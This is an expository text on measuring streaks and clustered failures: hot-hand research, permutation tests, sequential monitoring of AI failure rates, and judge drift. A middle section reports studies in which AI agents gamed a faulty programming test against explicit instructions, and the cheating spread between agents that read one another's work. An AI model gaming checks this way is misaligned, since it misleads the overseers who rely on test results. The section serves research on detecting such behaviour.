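People can be right that streakiness exists and still overestimate it. Gilovich and colleagues asked 100 basketball fans about an imaginary player who makes half of all shots. On average, the fans expected a 61% hit rate after a hit and 42% after a miss, a gap of 19 points after a single shot. In the Cornell experiment, the corrected gap between the hit rate after two hits and the hit rate after two misses was only 5.4 points.

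Free throws provide a cleaner comparison because players usually take them in pairs, with no overlapping streaks. The fans expected a player who makes 70% of free throws to make 74% after a hit and 66% after a miss, a gap of 8 points. Simonsohn reports that later studies with much more data put the real gap at 0 to 2 points, so the fans' estimate was at least four times the real gap. *Explaining to Gilovich about the hot hand* (2015), on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, also accepts that fans greatly overestimate the effect but agrees that it is real.

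The Cornell players also bet on their own shots. Simonsohn points out that they were much more likely to bet on a hit after making the previous shot (a correlation of 0.40), although the previous shot hardly predicted the next one. He simulated a player who went from the worst shooting percentage in the NBA to the best after three hits. Even for this player, the correlation between consecutive shots was only 0.17.

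Miller and Sanjurjo replied that we can learn little from these bets about the probabilities people had in mind. A player who bets on a hit whenever the chance seems to be above 50% will change the bet if that estimate moves from 49.9% to 50.1%. Simonsohn answered that people don't usually bet in such an all-or-nothing way, and that players whose hit rates were far from 50% showed the same pattern. That makes his interpretation plausible, but we can't tell from the bets how large a gap the players expected.

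Some evidence also suggests that people can recognize real streakiness. Miller and Sanjurjo reanalyzed the bets and found that players hit about 7 percentage points more often on shots that bettors had predicted would go in. In their own experiment, semi-professional players ranked their teammates by how much each one's shooting improved after three straight hits, without watching the test. The rankings agreed well with the results (a correlation of 0.60). But people may know which teammate is streakiest and still overestimate how streaky all of them are.

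In other settings, people make the opposite mistake, the gambler's fallacy, and expect a streak to end. Van den Berg, Doroc and colleagues (2026), in *Replication Report*, reanalyzed experiments in which people predicted the colors of balls in random sequences. The original study had found no robust gambler's fallacy when people gave probabilities instead of naming the next color. The reanalysis found strong evidence of the fallacy with both kinds of prediction, and the expectation of a reversal grew with the length of the streak. Miller and Sanjurjo suggest that streak selection bias may help this belief persist. People see many short sequences, in which reversals really are more common on average, and may not notice how few observations each average is based on.

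Most of the evidence suggests that people overestimate the hot hand, and the free-throw comparison is the most convincing. Ritzwoller and Romano are more cautious, because asking people about imaginary players can prompt them to think of streaks, and nobody has measured beliefs and real streakiness in directly comparable terms. They propose an experiment in which observers state the probability of a hit before every shot and earn more for accurate forecasts. It would need far more shots than previous experiments have used.

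## Testing whether failures cluster

A permutation test avoids streak selection bias without needing a formula for it. The analyst shuffles the logged outcomes and checks whether failures follow failures more often in the real order than in random order.

### The procedure

1. Choose a streak length, k, before looking at the results.
2. Find the failure rate among trials that follow k failures in a row, and subtract the failure rate among trials that follow k passes in a row.
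3. Put the same outcomes in random order and calculate the difference again. Repeat this many times, for example 9,999.
4. Add the real order to the shuffled ones and find the share of all 10,000 whose difference is at least as large as the real one. This share is the p-value.

The count should include the real order along with the shuffled ones because, if failures don't cluster, the real order is also a random order. *Randomization Inference* (Ritzwoller, Romano and Shaikh, 2025) shows that including it keeps the false-alarm rate at or below the stated level, however few shuffles the analyst runs.

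Choosing k in advance matters because the result can depend on it. When Ritzwoller and Romano ran this kind of test on the 1985 basketball shots, the p-values for streaks of one, two, three and four were 15%, 4%, 0.4% and 7%. An analyst who tried all four and reported the smallest p-value would have a much higher false-alarm rate than the stated 5%.

### A log of 20 trials

This invented log is short enough to test by hand, with a dot for each pass and an F for each failure:

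```
 1–10    ...FF.....
11–20    ...FFF....
```

Three of the five trials that follow a failure also fail (60%), compared with two of the fourteen that follow a pass (14.3%). The difference is 45.7 percentage points.

There are 15,504 ways to order 5 failures and 15 passes. We can group these orders by how many separate bunches of failures they contain, counting a lone failure as a bunch. For two bunches, there are 4 ways to divide the failures and 120 ways to place the bunches among the 16 gaps before, between and after the passes, which makes 480 orders.

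| Bunches of failures | Orders | Share | Difference in failure rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 0.1% | 73 to 93 points |
| 2 | 480 | 3.1% | 46 to 68 |
| 3 | 3,360 | 21.7% | 19 to 37 |
| 4 | 7,280 | 47.0% | −9 to 5 |
| 5 | 4,368 | 28.2% | −36 to −27 |

The differences vary within a row because a failure in the first or last trial changes the counts slightly. Only the orders in the top two rows have a difference at least as large as the real one, so the p-value is 496/15,504, or 3.2%.

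Three-quarters of the orders have four or five bunches, and nearly all of these have a negative difference. The average over all 15,504 orders is −1/19, or −5.3 points. Miller and Sanjurjo proved that for streaks of one this average is always −1/(n − 1), whatever the number of failures. Subtracting it from the observed difference gives a bias-corrected estimate:

45.7 − (−5.3) = 51.0 points

Longer streaks have no such simple formula, but the analyst can use the average of the shuffled differences. This correction is exact only if the trials are independent. If failures cluster, the size of the bias changes, so the corrected figure is approximate.

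### Why the false-alarm rate is right

Each shuffled log has the same length and the same number of failures as the real one, so it has the same bias. An analyst who instead compares the difference with zero will miss real clustering. In simulations of 100 fair coin tosses, Ritzwoller and Romano found that this kind of comparison with zero, designed to give false alarms 5% of the time, gave them 3.9% of the time for streaks of one and 1% of the time for streaks of four.

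They also proved that any test with exactly the stated false-alarm rate, whatever the true failure rate, must be a permutation test. The overall false-alarm rate is a weighted average of the rates for logs with no failures, one failure, two failures and so on. The weights depend on the true failure rate, which the analyst doesn't know. For a stated rate of 5%, the average can be 5% at every failure rate only if it is 5% for each number of failures. If the trials are independent, all orders with the same number of failures are equally likely, so the test must flag exactly 5% of those orders.

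In a short log, a significance level of exactly 5% may be impossible without tossing a coin in borderline cases. For the log above, the closest level that doesn't exceed 5% is 3.7%. Most people accept this slightly cautious test rather than toss a coin.

The guarantee requires every order to be equally likely when nothing clusters. Suppose a tester runs 50 prompts about weapons, which fail more often, and then 50 about cooking. The failures will bunch in the first half even if no outcome affects another. Running the prompts in random order solves this because the hard prompts are then equally likely to fall anywhere in the sequence. If the log already exists, the analyst can estimate a separate failure rate for each kind of trial. *The Hot Hand in Actual Game Situations* (2020) does this for basketball shots of varying difficulty and also allows for errors in the estimated rates.

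### Pooling logs

Most labs have many short logs from different testers, model versions or sessions. To test them together, the analyst shuffles the outcomes within each log, so each log keeps its own failure rate. After every round of shuffling, the analyst averages the differences across logs.

Shuffling outcomes across versions can produce false alarms. Suppose a log contains 5,000 trials of a version with a 2% failure rate, followed by 5,000 of a version with an 8% rate, all independent. As in the earlier example, the failure rate is 6.8% after a failure and 4.9% after a pass. A test that shuffles all 10,000 outcomes together would falsely detect clustering about 60% of the time. Shuffling within each version returns the false-alarm rate to 5%.

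### How many trials it takes

For streaks of one, the standard error of the difference is easy to derive. In n independent trials with failure rate p, about np trials follow a failure and n(1 − p) follow a pass. The variances of the two observed rates are therefore

p(1 − p)/np = (1 − p)/n and p(1 − p)/n(1 − p) = p/n

They add up to 1/n, so the standard error is 1/√n at any failure rate. For the 20-trial log it is 22 points, so the estimate of 51 points is very rough.

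To detect a difference d with 80% power and a one-sided false-alarm rate of 5%, the analyst needs about

n = (1.645 + 0.84)²/d² = 6.2/d²

This is accurate for failure rates near 50%. When failures are rare, clustering itself makes the measured difference more variable, and the test needs more trials:

| Failure rate after a pass | After a failure | Simple formula | With the extra variation |
|---|---|---|---|
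| 50% | 55% | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| 5% | 7% | 15,500 | 17,000 |
| 5% | 10% | 2,500 | 3,000 |
| 5% | 15% | 620 | 860 |

Detecting a rise in the failure rate from 5% to 10% between two versions took 430 trials of each. Detecting that the failure rate doubles after a failure takes 3,000 trials, because only about one trial in 20 follows a failure. *Explaining to Gilovich about the hot hand* gives a similar example from basketball, in which a player hits 50% of shots after a miss and 55% after a hit. Even with 1,000 shots, the standard error of the difference is 3.2 percentage points, so a test would detect the difference slightly less than half the time.

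Longer streaks cost much more. Ritzwoller and Romano's general formula for the variance of the difference, multiplied by n, is

[(1 − p)ᵏ + pᵏ] / [p(1 − p)]ᵏ⁻¹

At p = 50% this equals 2ᵏ⁻¹, so each extra trial in the streak doubles the number of trials needed to detect the same difference. At a failure rate of 5%, it is 19 for streaks of two and 380 for streaks of three. In a log of 1,000 trials at that rate, only two or three trials follow a pair of failures, which is too few for any method to learn much from.

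The best streak length also depends on how the clustering works. A test with k = 1 is the most powerful if the rate changes after a single outcome, but k = 3 is better if the rate changes only after three identical outcomes in a row. For rates near 50%, using the wrong one of these two tests requires about four times as many trials. For rare failures, k = 1 is nearly always the only practical choice.

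### When the cause is hidden

The measured difference can be much smaller than the effect that causes it. Suppose a system occasionally enters a bad state, perhaps because of a faulty server, in which it fails 23% of the time instead of 3%. The bad state lasts 10 trials on average and covers a tenth of all trials, so the overall failure rate is 5%. An analyst can see the failures but not the state.

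When a trial fails, there is a 46% chance that the system was in the bad state, and it may leave that state before the next trial. The next trial therefore fails 11.4% of the time, compared with 4.7% after a pass. That difference is 6.7 points, although the two states' failure rates differ by 20 points. This shrinkage, called attenuation, happens because one failure is weak evidence that the system is in the bad state.

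*Measurement Error and the Hot Hand* (Stone, 2012) showed that the correlation between the results of consecutive shots can be close to zero even when the correlation between the underlying chances of scoring is close to one. In the example above, the underlying failure rates of consecutive trials have a correlation of 0.89, but the outcomes have a correlation of only 0.07.

Miller and Sanjurjo prefer streaks of three because three hits in a row are better evidence of a hot state than one. The same is true of failures. After two failures, the next trial in the example fails 18% of the time, much closer to the bad state's 23%. But pairs of failures are so rare that a test based on them would need about four times as many trials as one based on single failures. At low failure rates, single failures are therefore better for detecting a hidden bad state, though longer streaks give a better idea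 of how bad it is.

Analysts can try to estimate the states directly with a hidden Markov model. Calvo, Armero and Spezia (2023), in *A Bayesian hidden Markov model for assessing the hot hand phenomenon*, fitted one with a "hot" and a "cold" state to 11,042 shots by the Miami Heat basketball team. For failure data, the simplest version has four unknowns: the failure rate in each state and the chance of switching out of each. Software searches for the values that best explain the whole sequence, and can then estimate the probability that the system was in the bad state at each trial.

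The model makes several assumptions:

- The analyst has chosen the right number of states.
- The failure rate is constant within each state, apart from known differences such as the distance of a shot.
- Outcomes are independent once the state is known.
- The chance of leaving a state doesn't depend on how long the system has been in it.

The last assumption would be wrong for a fault that engineers always repair after about an hour. A two-state model will also give estimates for two states even if there is only one. An analyst can check for this by fitting the model to the real log and to shuffled copies, then comparing how well it explains each. This is a permutation test with a different statistic, and its false-alarm rate is still correct.

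In *The Hot Hand in Professional Darts*, Ötting, Langrock and colleagues (2018) let a player's underlying form vary continuously because they doubted that it jumps between a few fixed levels. Their data covered 167,492 throws by 73 players, who throw three darts in a turn and then wait for the opponent. A player's form had a correlation of 0.73 from one dart to the next within a turn, but only 0.06 from the end of one turn to the start of the next, which was not clearly different from zero. A simpler model that ignored the breaks gave 0.49 throughout, which is too low within turns and too high between them. An analyst of AI logs should likewise record where each conversation or session begins, because dependence between outcomes may end there.

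### Clustering or a shift

A small p-value means that the order of the outcomes is unlikely to be random, but it doesn't show that one failure caused another. Clusters also appear when testers reuse a successful attack, or when sticky routing keeps sending a user's requests to the same server.

A change in the failure rate partway through a log also makes failures cluster. If the rate is 5% for 1,000 independent trials and 25% for the next 1,000, trials fail 21.7% of the time after a failure and 13.8% of the time after a pass. The permutation test will detect clustering in about 97% of such logs.

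To tell a shift from real clustering, the analyst can split the log at a known change, such as the release of a new version, and shuffle only within each part. If the evidence of clustering disappears, it probably came from a shift. The split point has to come from outside knowledge, because placing it just before a suspicious bunch of failures could make real clustering look like a shift. If no date is known, the analyst can shuffle within blocks of, say, 50 consecutive trials. This removes most of the effect of a shift, but the test can still find short clusters.

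Another check is to look further ahead than the next trial. The table compares the shift just described with the bad spells of about ten trials from the earlier example:

| Trials after the failure or pass | Difference with a shift | Difference with bad spells |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.8 points | 6.7 points |
| 10 | 7.8 | 2.3 |
| 50 | 7.6 | 0.0 |

The difference fades within a few dozen trials when bad spells are short, but stays almost constant when there is a shift. Spells and shifts differ partly in how long they last, since a bad spell that lasts for the rest of the log is a shift.

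### Cheating among AI agents

Neither check can establish that one failure causes another. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes how bad behavior seemed to spread through a swarm of agents via a message board. But agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. They may have behaved alike because they influenced one another or because the same kind of agent found the board.

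An experiment can settle this by changing what agents see. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one faulty test rejected every correct solution. They were told not to cheat by writing code specially for the test, and to report the problem if they couldn't complete the task. In most experiments, they could also read a record of teammates' submissions.

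Among agents who saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. This comparison appears to come from teams whose records arose naturally. Teammates worked on the same problem, so some of the gap could be due to problems that tempted everyone. Vaid's planted records are better evidence, because there the experimenter decided what each agent saw:

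| Model | No accepted cheat in the record | One accepted cheat |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% |

Each figure comes from about 78 agents, so chance can't explain these differences. One agent's cheating makes another's more likely. Rejecting the cheat helped only partly. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw them still cheated. Claude Opus 5.5 was an exception, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

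Vaid also found failures that clustered because they had a shared cause. In teams, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before they could see anyone else's work, compared with 7% of agents working alone. The team instructions included a sentence that said code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. When Vaid gave that sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated, and when Vaid left it out of the team instructions, 4 of 68 team agents cheated. In a log of the first round, whole teams would have had high rates of cheating even though no agent had influenced another.

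The effect partly carried over to new work. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat in their first record, 70% cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, even though the second record was empty. The rate was 32% among agents whose first record had also been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. Most of the dependence therefore ended at the handoff, as it had at the break for the darts players.

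In the largest experiment, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, each with one planted cheater. Agents saw the work of six neighbors, with no label showing whether it had been accepted. On one problem, the share of agents who cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with a cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On the other problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. If the 44% and 2% combine both problems, some of that gap reflects the difference between the problems, and an analyst would need to compare agents with and without a cheating neighbor separately for each problem.

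Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, used only programming problems with a faulty test, and ran about 80% of the agents on a single model, so the results don't show how often cheating spreads in ordinary use. But they do make it unsafe to treat agents that read one another's work as independent trials. The network experiment's 9,167 agent results came from only 12 networks. Cheating reached 34% of agents in networks with random links and 26% in those where an agent's neighbors were also linked to one another, but Vaid acknowledges that the experiment had little power to distinguish that difference from chance.

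## Watching results as they arrive without raising false alarms

The tests so far assume that an analyst collects all the trials and then analyzes them once. But people who monitor an AI system in use usually check a dashboard every day, or after every batch of tests, and act when the numbers look bad. Each check is another opportunity for a significant result to occur by chance, and an ordinary test doesn't account for that.

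### What repeated looks do to an ordinary test

Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, shows how quickly the problem grows. The table assumes that two treatments are equally good and that someone tests the difference at the 5% level at equally spaced points:

| Number of looks | Chance of at least one false alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
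| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 53% |
| Endless | 100% |

Five tests at the 5% level on separate sets of data would give at least one false alarm 23% of the time, but five looks at one growing set would do so only 14% of the time, because each look includes the data from the earlier ones. However, the observed difference, measured in standard errors, keeps fluctuating as data arrive, so it will eventually pass any fixed limit if someone keeps looking forever.

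Medical researchers had this problem long before AI developers did. In Pocock's survey, researchers in 33 of 40 cancer trials had analyzed results while the trial was still running. Of the 38 trials whose researchers answered a question about rules for stopping early, 22 had none.

There are four standard remedies. To compare them, suppose a lab knows from a very long log that its model fails 5% of the time, and wants to find out as soon as possible whether a new version fails 10% of the time. The calculations for this example are illustrations and assume independent trials.

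### Planned looks

The simplest remedy is a *group sequential test*, in which the analyst decides beforehand how many times to look and uses a stricter significance level than usual at each look. To keep the overall false-alarm rate at 5%, Pocock's level is 1.58% for five looks and 1.06% for ten. The James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article* credits McPherson with publishing nearly the same figure for ten looks four years before Pocock.

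Pocock applied the five-look rule to a real comparison of two drug combinations for lymphoma. At the last look, tumors had shrunk in 31 of 59 patients on one combination and 23 of 67 on the other. The p-value was about 4%, which would have been significant in a single test but was above the rule's 1.58% threshold. Pocock called the result "interesting but inconclusive".

In the running example, a single test with 80% power needs a little over 200 trials of the new version. If the lab instead checks the results every 50 trials, it would need up to about 250, because the stricter significance level makes each test less sensitive. But if the failure rate really is 10%, the lab could stop after about 165 trials on average.

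The O'Brien–Fleming method sets a very strict threshold at first and relaxes it later. *Comparison of two strategies for initiating renal replacement therapy* describes a kidney treatment trial that planned three looks at the data, with significance levels of 0.15%, 1.81% and 4.37%. This raised the number of patients needed from 546 to only 560. The early looks can catch only very large effects, but the final test is nearly as sensitive as it would be without them.

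### Weighing the evidence after every trial

Abraham Wald's *sequential probability ratio test*, from the 1940s, lets the analyst look after every trial. It keeps a running ratio of how probable the results are under "worse" (a 10% failure rate) to how probable they are under "no change" (5%). The ratio starts at 1, and each trial multiplies it:

- a failure multiplies it by 0.10 / 0.05 = 2
- a pass multiplies it by 0.90 / 0.95 = 0.947

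The analyst sets two limits on the ratio. Suppose the lab concludes that the new version is worse if the ratio reaches 20, and that nothing has changed if it falls to 0.2. Starting from 1, five failures in a row raise the ratio to 32, and thirty passes in a row bring it below 0.2.

With these limits, the test gives a false alarm about 3% of the time and misses a real doubling about 19% of the time. It takes about 90 trials on average if the rate is still 5%, and about 110 if it is 10%. A fixed-size test with the same error rates would need around 180 trials.

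The test takes longer when the truth lies between the two hypotheses, but it still ends. *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis* overstates the delay in claiming that the test then continues forever. In the example, the worst case is a failure rate of about 7.2%, at which the ratio has no tendency to rise or fall. The test then takes about 140 trials on average, and its answer is little better than a guess.

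### E-processes

Wald's test ends with a decision, but a lab that monitors a live system wants to keep watching. The lab can drop the lower limit and keep updating the ratio indefinitely, raising an alarm if it reaches 20. The ratio is then an *e-process*, a running measure of evidence against "no change" that the analyst may check after every trial.

An e-process works like a gambler's money in a fair game. If the failure rate is 5%, the expected multiplier for each trial is

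0.05 × 2 + 0.95 × 0.947 = 1

so a gambler who bets on failures can't expect to gain. A gambler who starts with $1 in a fair game and can't go into debt has at most a one-in-20 chance of ever holding $20. This rule, called Ville's inequality, means that the probability of a false alarm is at most 5% over the whole life of the monitor, however often anyone looks. In the example it is about 4%, because a failure usually takes the ratio past 20 rather than exactly to it.

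The speed of detection depends on the average growth of the ratio's logarithm. If the failure rate is 10%, each trial adds

0.10 × ln 2 + 0.90 × ln 0.947 = 0.0207

on average. Reaching 20 requires a total of ln 20 = 3.00, and 3.00 / 0.0207 is about 145 trials. Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi (2026), in *Bayes, E-values, and Testing*, checked this kind of calculation by simulating a test of a 50% rate against a 65% rate. The formula predicted 66 trials and the simulated average was 68, but the standard deviation was 53. In the running example it would be about 130, so some real shifts would take 300 trials or more to detect.

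The lab's choice of 10% also matters. If the rate rises to 20%, the same e-process needs only about 31 trials to raise an alarm. If it rises to 7%, the ratio tends to shrink, and the lab may never get an alarm. The lab can address this by averaging several e-processes aimed at different rates, since the average is also an e-process. Using the highest one instead is not valid. Polson and colleagues illustrate this with two gamblers, one who bets everything on heads and one who bets everything on tails. After one toss of a fair coin, the richer gambler has always doubled their money.

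A long stable period delays detection of a later increase. At a 5% failure rate, each trial lowers the logarithm of the e-process by 0.0167 on average, so after 500 stable trials the e-process has typically fallen to about 1/4,000. If the failure rate then doubles, the e-process takes roughly 400 trials to get back to 1, and the usual 145 after that to reach the alarm threshold.

The lab can shorten the delay by dividing its stake among several starting dates. Suppose it plans 1,000 trials and puts one-twentieth of the stake on a new e-process every 50 trials. The e-process that starts at trial 501 has no earlier losses to make up, and it can trigger the alarm alone by reaching 400. That takes about 290 trials instead of 550, and the chance of ever raising a false alarm is still at most 5%.

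Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, treats every trial as a possible starting date, so the monitor can run without a planned end. But the stake has to be split across infinitely many dates, and trial 501 gets only about 1/250,000 of it. Farran acknowledges that the method can be slow after long stable periods, partly for this reason. Merad, Martinon and Raki (2026), in *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe similar slowness in a monitor that averages all past batches, and suggest averaging only the recent ones.

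### The CUSUM chart

The *CUSUM chart* (short for "cumulative sum"), which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, solves the problem of quiet periods more simply. It uses the same multipliers, but the analyst resets the ratio to 1 whenever it falls below 1, so the ratio is still close to 1 after 500 stable trials. If the failure rate then doubles, the alarm comes about 110 trials later on average.

The resets also remove the lifetime guarantee. The gambler now gets new money after every loss, so a false alarm is certain eventually. What the analyst can control is the average time between false alarms, by changing the limit:

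| Alarm limit | Average trials between false alarms at a 5% rate | Average trials to detect a 10% rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,300 | 110 |
| 100 | 7,400 | 190 |
| 400 | 30,000 | 250 |

Raising the limit from 20 to 400 makes false alarms more than 20 times rarer and slightly more than doubles the delay. A limit of 20 would therefore be a poor choice for a busy system, although it is reasonable for an e-process.

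A chart that averages 30,000 trials before a false alarm can still raise one much earlier. In simulations of a CUSUM chart for probability forecasts, *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) found that the times to a false alarm closely followed a geometric distribution, which describes the wait for an event that is equally likely at every step. With an average of 30,000, the chance of a false alarm within the first 3,200 trials is about 10%.

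Ready-made formulas for the average number of trials between false alarms can mislead when failures are rare. *Label-Free Performance Monitoring of Wireless Foundation Models* (2026) uses one, Siegmund's approximation, for scores that roughly follow a bell curve. In the running example with a limit of 20, this formula gives about 2,400 trials instead of 1,300. Measuring the average directly is safer. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), which tries to detect when a language model starts making things up, does this by running its detector over a long stretch of text without hallucinations and dividing the text's length by the number of alarms.

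Limits that work for one system may also fail on another. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) developed a CUSUM rule on GPT-4o-mini to detect declining answers in long conversations. Applied unchanged to other models, the rule caught only 6 of 18 declines on Llama 3 70B and 1 of 18 on Gemma 3 12B. *KAISEN* (2026), a system for auditing medical risk models, caught 40 of 48 artificial shifts at its standard setting but raised 27 false alarms. In a smaller test, its strictest setting raised no false alarms, but its average delay was four times that of the loosest setting.

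### Choosing a method

The best choice depends mainly on whether the monitoring has an end and what a false alarm costs.

| Method | False alarms in the example | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|
| Planned looks | 5% over all five looks | A test with a fixed end and a few scheduled reviews |
| Sequential probability ratio test | About 3% per test | A decision whether to release a version |
| E-process | At most 5% ever | Monitoring in which each alarm is costly, such as one that triggers a public warning |
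| CUSUM | One per 1,300 trials on average, at a limit of 20 | Permanent monitoring by a team that can investigate an occasional false alarm |

A method without a lifetime guarantee can work better in practice than one with it. Farran compared an e-process with seven common drift detectors, run at their default settings, on 10,000 simulated streams. During 2,500 stable observations, four of the seven detectors raised a false alarm in at least 90% of streams, compared with 3.8% for the e-process. ADWIN, a detector without a lifetime guarantee, raised one in only 0.9% of streams. It also detected an abrupt change after 27 observations, while the e-process took 77. On a longer stream, however, ADWIN's false alarms would continue to accumulate.

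Even an e-process can give too many false alarms if its assumptions are wrong. If it assumes a failure rate of 5% but the unchanged rate is really 6%, the chance of a false alarm rises from 4% to about 18%. A lab that is unsure of the old rate should use a value near the top of that rate's confidence interval, even though this slows detection.

Clustering causes false alarms too. If 40% of failures are immediately followed by another, the expected multiplier after a failure is 1.37 instead of 1, so the game is no longer fair. Xie (2026) argues in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* that a deployed model's outcomes generally depend on one another, because users react to earlier answers and models keep a conversation's history. Recording one outcome per conversation, rather than one per message, removes some of this dependence.

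Red-teamers also choose their next attack based on earlier results. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) uses e-values, the building blocks of e-processes, because they remain valid when attacks are chosen this way. But the "no change" hypothesis has to cover every attack the testers might choose. In the running example, the hypothesis would be that no attack succeeds more than 5% of the time. An alarm would then be good evidence that the model has a weakness, but not that the weakness is new.

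### Stopping an evaluation early

The same methods can save money when a lab evaluates a model. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) applied Pocock's method to records of 206 models that interpret images and text, on a benchmark of 14,400 questions. Estimating a model's score to within 3 points took about 15% of the questions, to within 2 points about 30%, and to within 1.5 points about half.

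They also compared 1,000 pairs drawn from the top 50 models, stopping when a difference became significant. When two models were more than 2 points apart, the method usually skipped at least 60% of the questions. When they were less than 1.2 points apart, it typically used the whole benchmark. An analyst who didn't care about small differences could skip more questions by also stopping once the models were clearly within 2 points of each other.

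The adaptive method separated 76% of the pairs, compared with 55% for a fixed test of 1,200 questions. But the adaptive method could continue to all 14,400 questions when necessary, so its higher rate doesn't show that it uses each question better. Arviv and colleagues acknowledge that their fixed-size test is more powerful for the same number of questions. They did not correct for comparing many pairs, and their calculations rely on the bell curve, which is a poor approximation for rare failures.

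*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) presents a tool from the UK's AI Security Institute that stops testing when the estimate is precise enough. In nine trial evaluations of about 2,000 runs each, it would have removed 57% to 97% of the runs. Scores from the shortened evaluations differed from the full scores by 0.6 percentage points on average and 2.2 at most.

Those evaluations stopped when the interval was less than 5 points wide. That may be precise enough for a capability score near 50%, but 5 points is the whole gap between a 5% and a 10% failure rate. The tool is designed to require more precision when a model almost never succeeds at a task, because a single success could reveal a dangerous ability. If the estimated success rate is below 1%, the tool treats the interval as five times wider than it is. None of the nine evaluations had a rate that low, so Pilditch tested this safeguard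 separately.

Stopping early can also distort the estimate. If the lab in the running example gets five failures in its first five trials, the e-process correctly raises an alarm, but the observed failure rate is 100%. An ordinary confidence interval doesn't correct for this, because it is valid only for a number of trials chosen beforehand. Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, instead use a *confidence sequence*, a series of intervals that have at least a 95% chance of all containing the true rate. The method runs an e-process against every possible rate and keeps the rates whose e-processes have not reached 20.

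Hsu and Shekhar hoped to narrow the interval faster by choosing the most informative questions, based on how earlier models had answered them. Choosing questions at random sometimes worked better. Their analysis suggests this happens because the predictions can be wrong, and because a method that rarely picks some questions has to leave room for error on those it has little information about.

### When the judge changes

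An alarm may also come from a change in the judge rather than in the model. This can happen without warning if the judge is a commercial AI model that its developer updates.

Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, proposes a way to tell whether the judge or the AI system has changed. Before monitoring begins, people label a fixed set of "anchor" items. During monitoring, the current judge regularly scores some of them again. The anchors and their labels never change, so if the judge's scores drift from the labels, the judge must have changed. One e-process tracks the anchors and another tracks the AI system's new outputs.

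Li tested this on two public datasets. HelpSteer2 contains answers from AI assistants, which people rated on five qualities such as correctness. TL;DR contains summaries, which people rated on four. Each simulated stream had 1,200 items, with any change coming after item 300, and the judge scored one of 200 anchors after every fifth item. For one of the changes, Li replaced the judge, a version of Google's Gemini, with a newer and slightly more lenient one. Li compared the e-process on the anchors with two other methods, using 60 streams for each condition:

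| Method | False alarms with no drift (HelpSteer2, TL;DR) | Detected the lenient judge (HelpSteer2, TL;DR) |
|---|---|---|
| Rolling z-test | 75%, 67% | 73%, 83% |
| Page–Hinkley, a relative of CUSUM | 8%, 3% | 8%, 40% |
| E-process | 3%, 3% | 97%, 83% |

The rolling z-test, which Li describes as standard industry practice, tests the most recent scores at the 5% level every time a new one arrives. Its false-alarm rates are higher than Pocock's 37% for 100 looks, partly because a rolling window drops old data, so the looks overlap less and there are more separate opportunities for a false alarm. An alarm is weak evidence of drift, because most streams with no drift also trigger one. In the streams where the judge changed, 16 of 60 alarms on HelpSteer2 and 10 of 60 on TL;DR came before the change.

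To give alarms worth acting on, the e-process needed much more data than the z-test appeared to need. On HelpSteer2, it typically took about 500 items after the change to detect the lenient judge.

A stricter judge is a harder case because its lower scores can make the AI system look worse. Li created one by telling the same model to grade more severely. If the anchor alarm came before the system alarm, or within 300 items after it, the rule attributed the change to the judge. This happened in 110 of 120 streams on HelpSteer2 and in all 120 on TL;DR. But the system had really become worse in half of these streams, and Li counts "judge" as the right answer there too. After a "judge" verdict, a team should therefore correct the judge and then test the system again.

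The method also needs enough anchors. In a test with an artificial change in the judge, with 50 anchors and one re-scoring every 20 items, the rule wrongly attributed the change to the system in 48 of 60 streams on HelpSteer2 and 58 of 60 on TL;DR. The judge's stricter scores had set off the system alarm long before the anchor alarm went off.

### Many models and many harms

A lab that monitors 30 kinds of harm has 30 chances of a false alarm, even if it monitors each one correctly. It could combine them into a single failure rate, but then it might miss a problem in just one of them. If one category doubles from 5% to 10% and the other 29 stay at 5%, the overall rate rises only to 5.2%. In one of Li's experiments, a decline affected a single topic, and a monitor that pooled all topics never detected it.

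*Family-wise control* limits the probability of even one false alarm across all the series. The simplest version, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of series. With e-processes, the alarm limit is multiplied by that number, so 30 series need a limit of 600 instead of 20. Detecting a doubling in one category then takes about 310 trials of that category instead of 145. The delay grows more slowly than the limit because the evidence multiplies with each trial.

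*False-discovery control* is less strict. It limits the average share of alarms that are false, allowing some false alarms in order to find more real changes. The usual method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, ranks the p-values from smallest to largest. With 100 series and a limit of 10%, the analyst compares the smallest p-value with 0.1%, the next with 0.2%, and so on. The analyst then finds the last p-value below its threshold and flags that series and all those ranked before it.

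Suppose the six smallest p-values are 0.02%, 0.09%, 0.21%, 0.35%, 0.48% and 1.9%, and all the larger ones miss their thresholds. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure flags five series. The Bonferroni correction flags only one, because it requires a p-value below 0.05%. A team deciding which logs to read first is better served by the list of five. A lab about to announce that a particular model has become more dangerous should use family-wise control, because a limit on the average share of false flags gives little assurance about any single one. The Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee also requires the series to be independent or to tend to rise and fall together.

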